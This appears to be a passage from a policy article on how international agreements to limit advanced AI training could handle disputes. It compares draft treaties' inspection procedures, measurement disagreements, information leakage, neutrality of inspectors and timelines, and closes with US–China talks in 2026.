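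Harack and colleagues suggest adding a third system from a credible outside party to the monitors on a data center's network, which could automatically alert everyone if the commitments did not match. They also consider having several neutral data centers in different countries, so that more than one can check important work after "a red flag or political challenge". A second facility would help if the first was faulty or corrupt, but not if both ran the same flawed test.

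Harack and colleagues do attach a fixed consequence to missing data in one of their ideas, which involves small data centers in shipping containers that a military could move around without revealing where they are. If a container lost contact for longer than an agreed number of seconds, its owner would automatically have to bring it in for reinspection, without anyone first having to prove bad faith. Apart from built-in measures like this, their report doesn't cover most enforcement, including sanctions and war.

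### Clauses on disputes

Two draft treaties cover the politics in more detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The other, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is closely related and appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both would stop states from developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. Daley's article *Proving the Negative* (August 2026) considers a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them.

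| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Daley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical body | A shared body, plus separate US and Chinese verification efforts | The secretariat of a new international agency | A jointly governed secretariat |
| Time to answer a concern | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify | The same | No figure |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Within 24 hours, if the council agrees by consensus | Within 24 hours, if a majority of the council agrees | Managed access at the secretariat's request |
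| Who decides | An executive council | An executive council | Left open |
| Consequences | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, possibly force | The same | Graduated, such as more inspections or lost market access |

In both drafts, a state with a concern notifies the other state and the council. The accused state must "acknowledge this notification within 36 hours, and provide clarification within 5 days". If that does not resolve the matter, the council can ask the technical body to "compile additional documentation, convene closed technical sessions, and recommend resolution measures". The council can also consider a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a suspected site at another state's request.

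The main difference is who can block the inspection. Scher and colleagues write that it "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could stop an inspection of its own data centers. The draft on the book's website has a council of 15, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and requires only a majority. A great power could still lobby other members but could not block the inspection alone.

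Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run its own verification effort. The technical body would have to give both states all its information, unfiltered. Both would then be working from the same data, but they could still reach opposite conclusions. Under the article on disputes, such a disagreement would go to the council, where the same two states would again be on opposite sides.

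Neither draft's dispute article has a rule for conflicting measurements. Suppose a state reports 0.95 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run and an inspector estimates 1.10 × 10^24. The first figure is below the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and the second is above it. The council would have no tolerance band or standard of proof to apply. Neither article requires a repeat measurement or provides for arbitration, which the IAEA's model agreement offers for some disputes.

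The website draft settles one possible difference in advance by counting operations either in the format the chips used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher number. It defines FLOP by the "operations done", which suggests, but does not state, that repeated operations count too.

The same draft is much less careful about fault. Development that breaks the limits without the agency's authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A developer that exceeded a limit by miscounting could therefore be presumed to have that aim, which is harsh when two methods applied in good faith may give counts that differ by a factor of 1.4.

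The presumption matters because both drafts allow a state to take *protective actions*, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the council reviews them. But the article does not define credible evidence or require a ruling before a state acts. In their notes, the drafters say they hope the dispute procedure is fast enough for states to wait for it.

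Scher and colleagues accept this danger because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, so waiting too long could be worse than acting on a mistake. Even on that view, the rule is risky when the evidence is a biased measurement. US officials believed for years that Soviet tests had probably exceeded the legal limit, and much of their evidence came from a faulty correction. The drafts need a higher standard for using force than for sending inspectors, but they do not state one.

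Daley's consequences are easier to match to the strength of the evidence, because a suspicion can lead to more inspections and a proven breach can lead to the loss of market access. The two states would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach. Daley does not propose a tribunal or say who would judge ambiguous evidence, and argues that no cryptographic protocol can settle that question.

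More general proposals appeared in November 2026. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and use of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Shih and colleagues divide verification into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treat them as complementary. An agreement that used all three would need a way to resolve conflicts between their results.

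### Does an investigation reveal too much?

Daley takes one objection from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows a state is complying can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. A single data center may serve civilian customers, intelligence agencies and the military. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

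Disputes make this worse because the verifier needs more than the routine information to investigate them. To explain a failed re-run, the verifier might first ask for the declared settings, then for the custom software, and finally for the record itself. Each step would make the cause clearer but also reveal more of what the prover wants to hide. The two draft treaties limit how often a rival can exploit this by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state, unless the council changes the number.

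Negotiators would probably bargain hard over that limit. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

Sealed evaluation reduces the problem by restricting what the verifier can learn. Cankaya cites CIVET, a nuclear warhead inspection system that analyzed radiation measurements with jointly developed software and showed inspectors only whether the warhead passed. In the *Agentic Witnessing* protocol, an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, so the answers to a hundred questions would reveal at most 200 bits. But a "false" without an explanation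 gives the prover little to rebut and the verifier little to act on.

Daley thinks restricting the answers will not remove the problem. A rival can use a long series of harmless reports to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially by combining them with satellite pictures and power data. Better AI makes such inferences easier, and a state has to consider what future systems could extract from data it hands over today. The state may respond by sharing less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

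To slow this cycle, Daley proposes testing how much each mechanism leaks under repeated questions, limiting how long anyone keeps the data, and letting the inspected state audit how others handled the data. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but Daley notes that these results do not show the approach would work against a hostile state.

The objection is strongest against visits to military or mixed-use sites. It is weaker when the parties only need to re-run one disputed record inside the prover's own building. An agreement could therefore require the parties to complete all the sealed tests before anyone asks for a visit. It would need an exception for suspected undeclared sites, because there are no records from them to test.

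### Who could be neutral?

The United States and China may not accept any third party as neutral on a technology as important as AI. They would probably inspect each other, as the parties did in 95% of the bilateral treaties examined by Uppsala University (2026). Of the multilateral treaties, 47.4% used inspectors from an institution. A neutral secretariat can coordinate inspections among many states, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

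Mutual inspection gives both sides experts they trust, but nobody to settle disagreements between them. The two draft treaties try to solve this by having both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection approve the inspectors. This makes the team's findings harder to reject, but it also gives the accused state another way to delay unless the parties have already approved enough inspectors.

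Cankaya's design requires less trust in the third party. The third party's computer cannot release anything alone or outvote either state, so a biased third party could block a verdict but not impose one. The states would still have to agree on whose computer to install, and neither could easily prove that a complex one was safe. Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

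An outside expert would be more useful for settling narrow technical questions, such as whether a particular chip is faulty, than for deciding whether a government acted in bad faith. The states could accept different experts for different questions. None of the proposals describes this, although Daley suggests a jointly trusted panel for the more sensitive tests of a system's weaknesses.

### Could an inquiry finish in time?

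At 43% utilization, the 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example perform about 0.37 × 10^24 operations a day. They would pass the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in less than three days. By the end of the five days that the accused state has to reply, the chips would have performed 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and by the time inspectors could enter a day later, 2.2 × 10^24. The five-day deadline is shorter than the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a reply, but the procedure could not stop this run from crossing the limit.

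Scher and colleagues deliberately set that limit low, so crossing it would not necessarily produce a dangerous system. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The same chips would need 11 days to reach that total. Inspectors could interrupt a run of that size if the council approved the visit quickly, but the dispute article sets no deadline for the council. Scher and colleagues also say that the five-day period may need to be shorter.

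Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a fast way to challenge a suspicious run. Harack and colleagues point out that the verifier and the prover may want different timetables. The verifier generally prefers short delays, while a longer delay before the prover reveals its data can protect the prover's secrets.

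A temporary pause on the disputed chips would give investigators more time. The dispute articles in the two drafts do not provide for one, because the council can add restrictions only after it finds a violation. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. If they last five years, six idle days waste about $1 million, which is tolerable for an occasional mistake. But if a rival used all 20 annual inspections on the same data center, and each caused a six-day pause, the chips would be idle for a third of the year. A pause would need to end automatically unless the investigators found something, and a state that repeatedly raised unfounded concerns should lose the right to ask for one.

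### US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have only recently agreed to discuss AI safety. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the planned talks as one of the main results of the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the talks as a formal outcome, but the United States had not issued a matching statement when the Asia Society wrote.

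In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, still described the government dialogue as upcoming. It recommended starting with limited exchanges about emerging threats and how to test models for dangerous abilities. Unofficial talks between experts could cover less sensitive subjects. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, hoped for more from a meeting planned for September and urged the two presidents to issue a joint statement afterwards.

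Verification still appears to be at the research stage. On 24 November, Shih and colleagues wrote that finding arrangements both countries could accept would also require discussions with the relevant authorities and companies. The two governments do not appear to have agreed on what to measure, so they have no shared rule for handling measurements that disagree.
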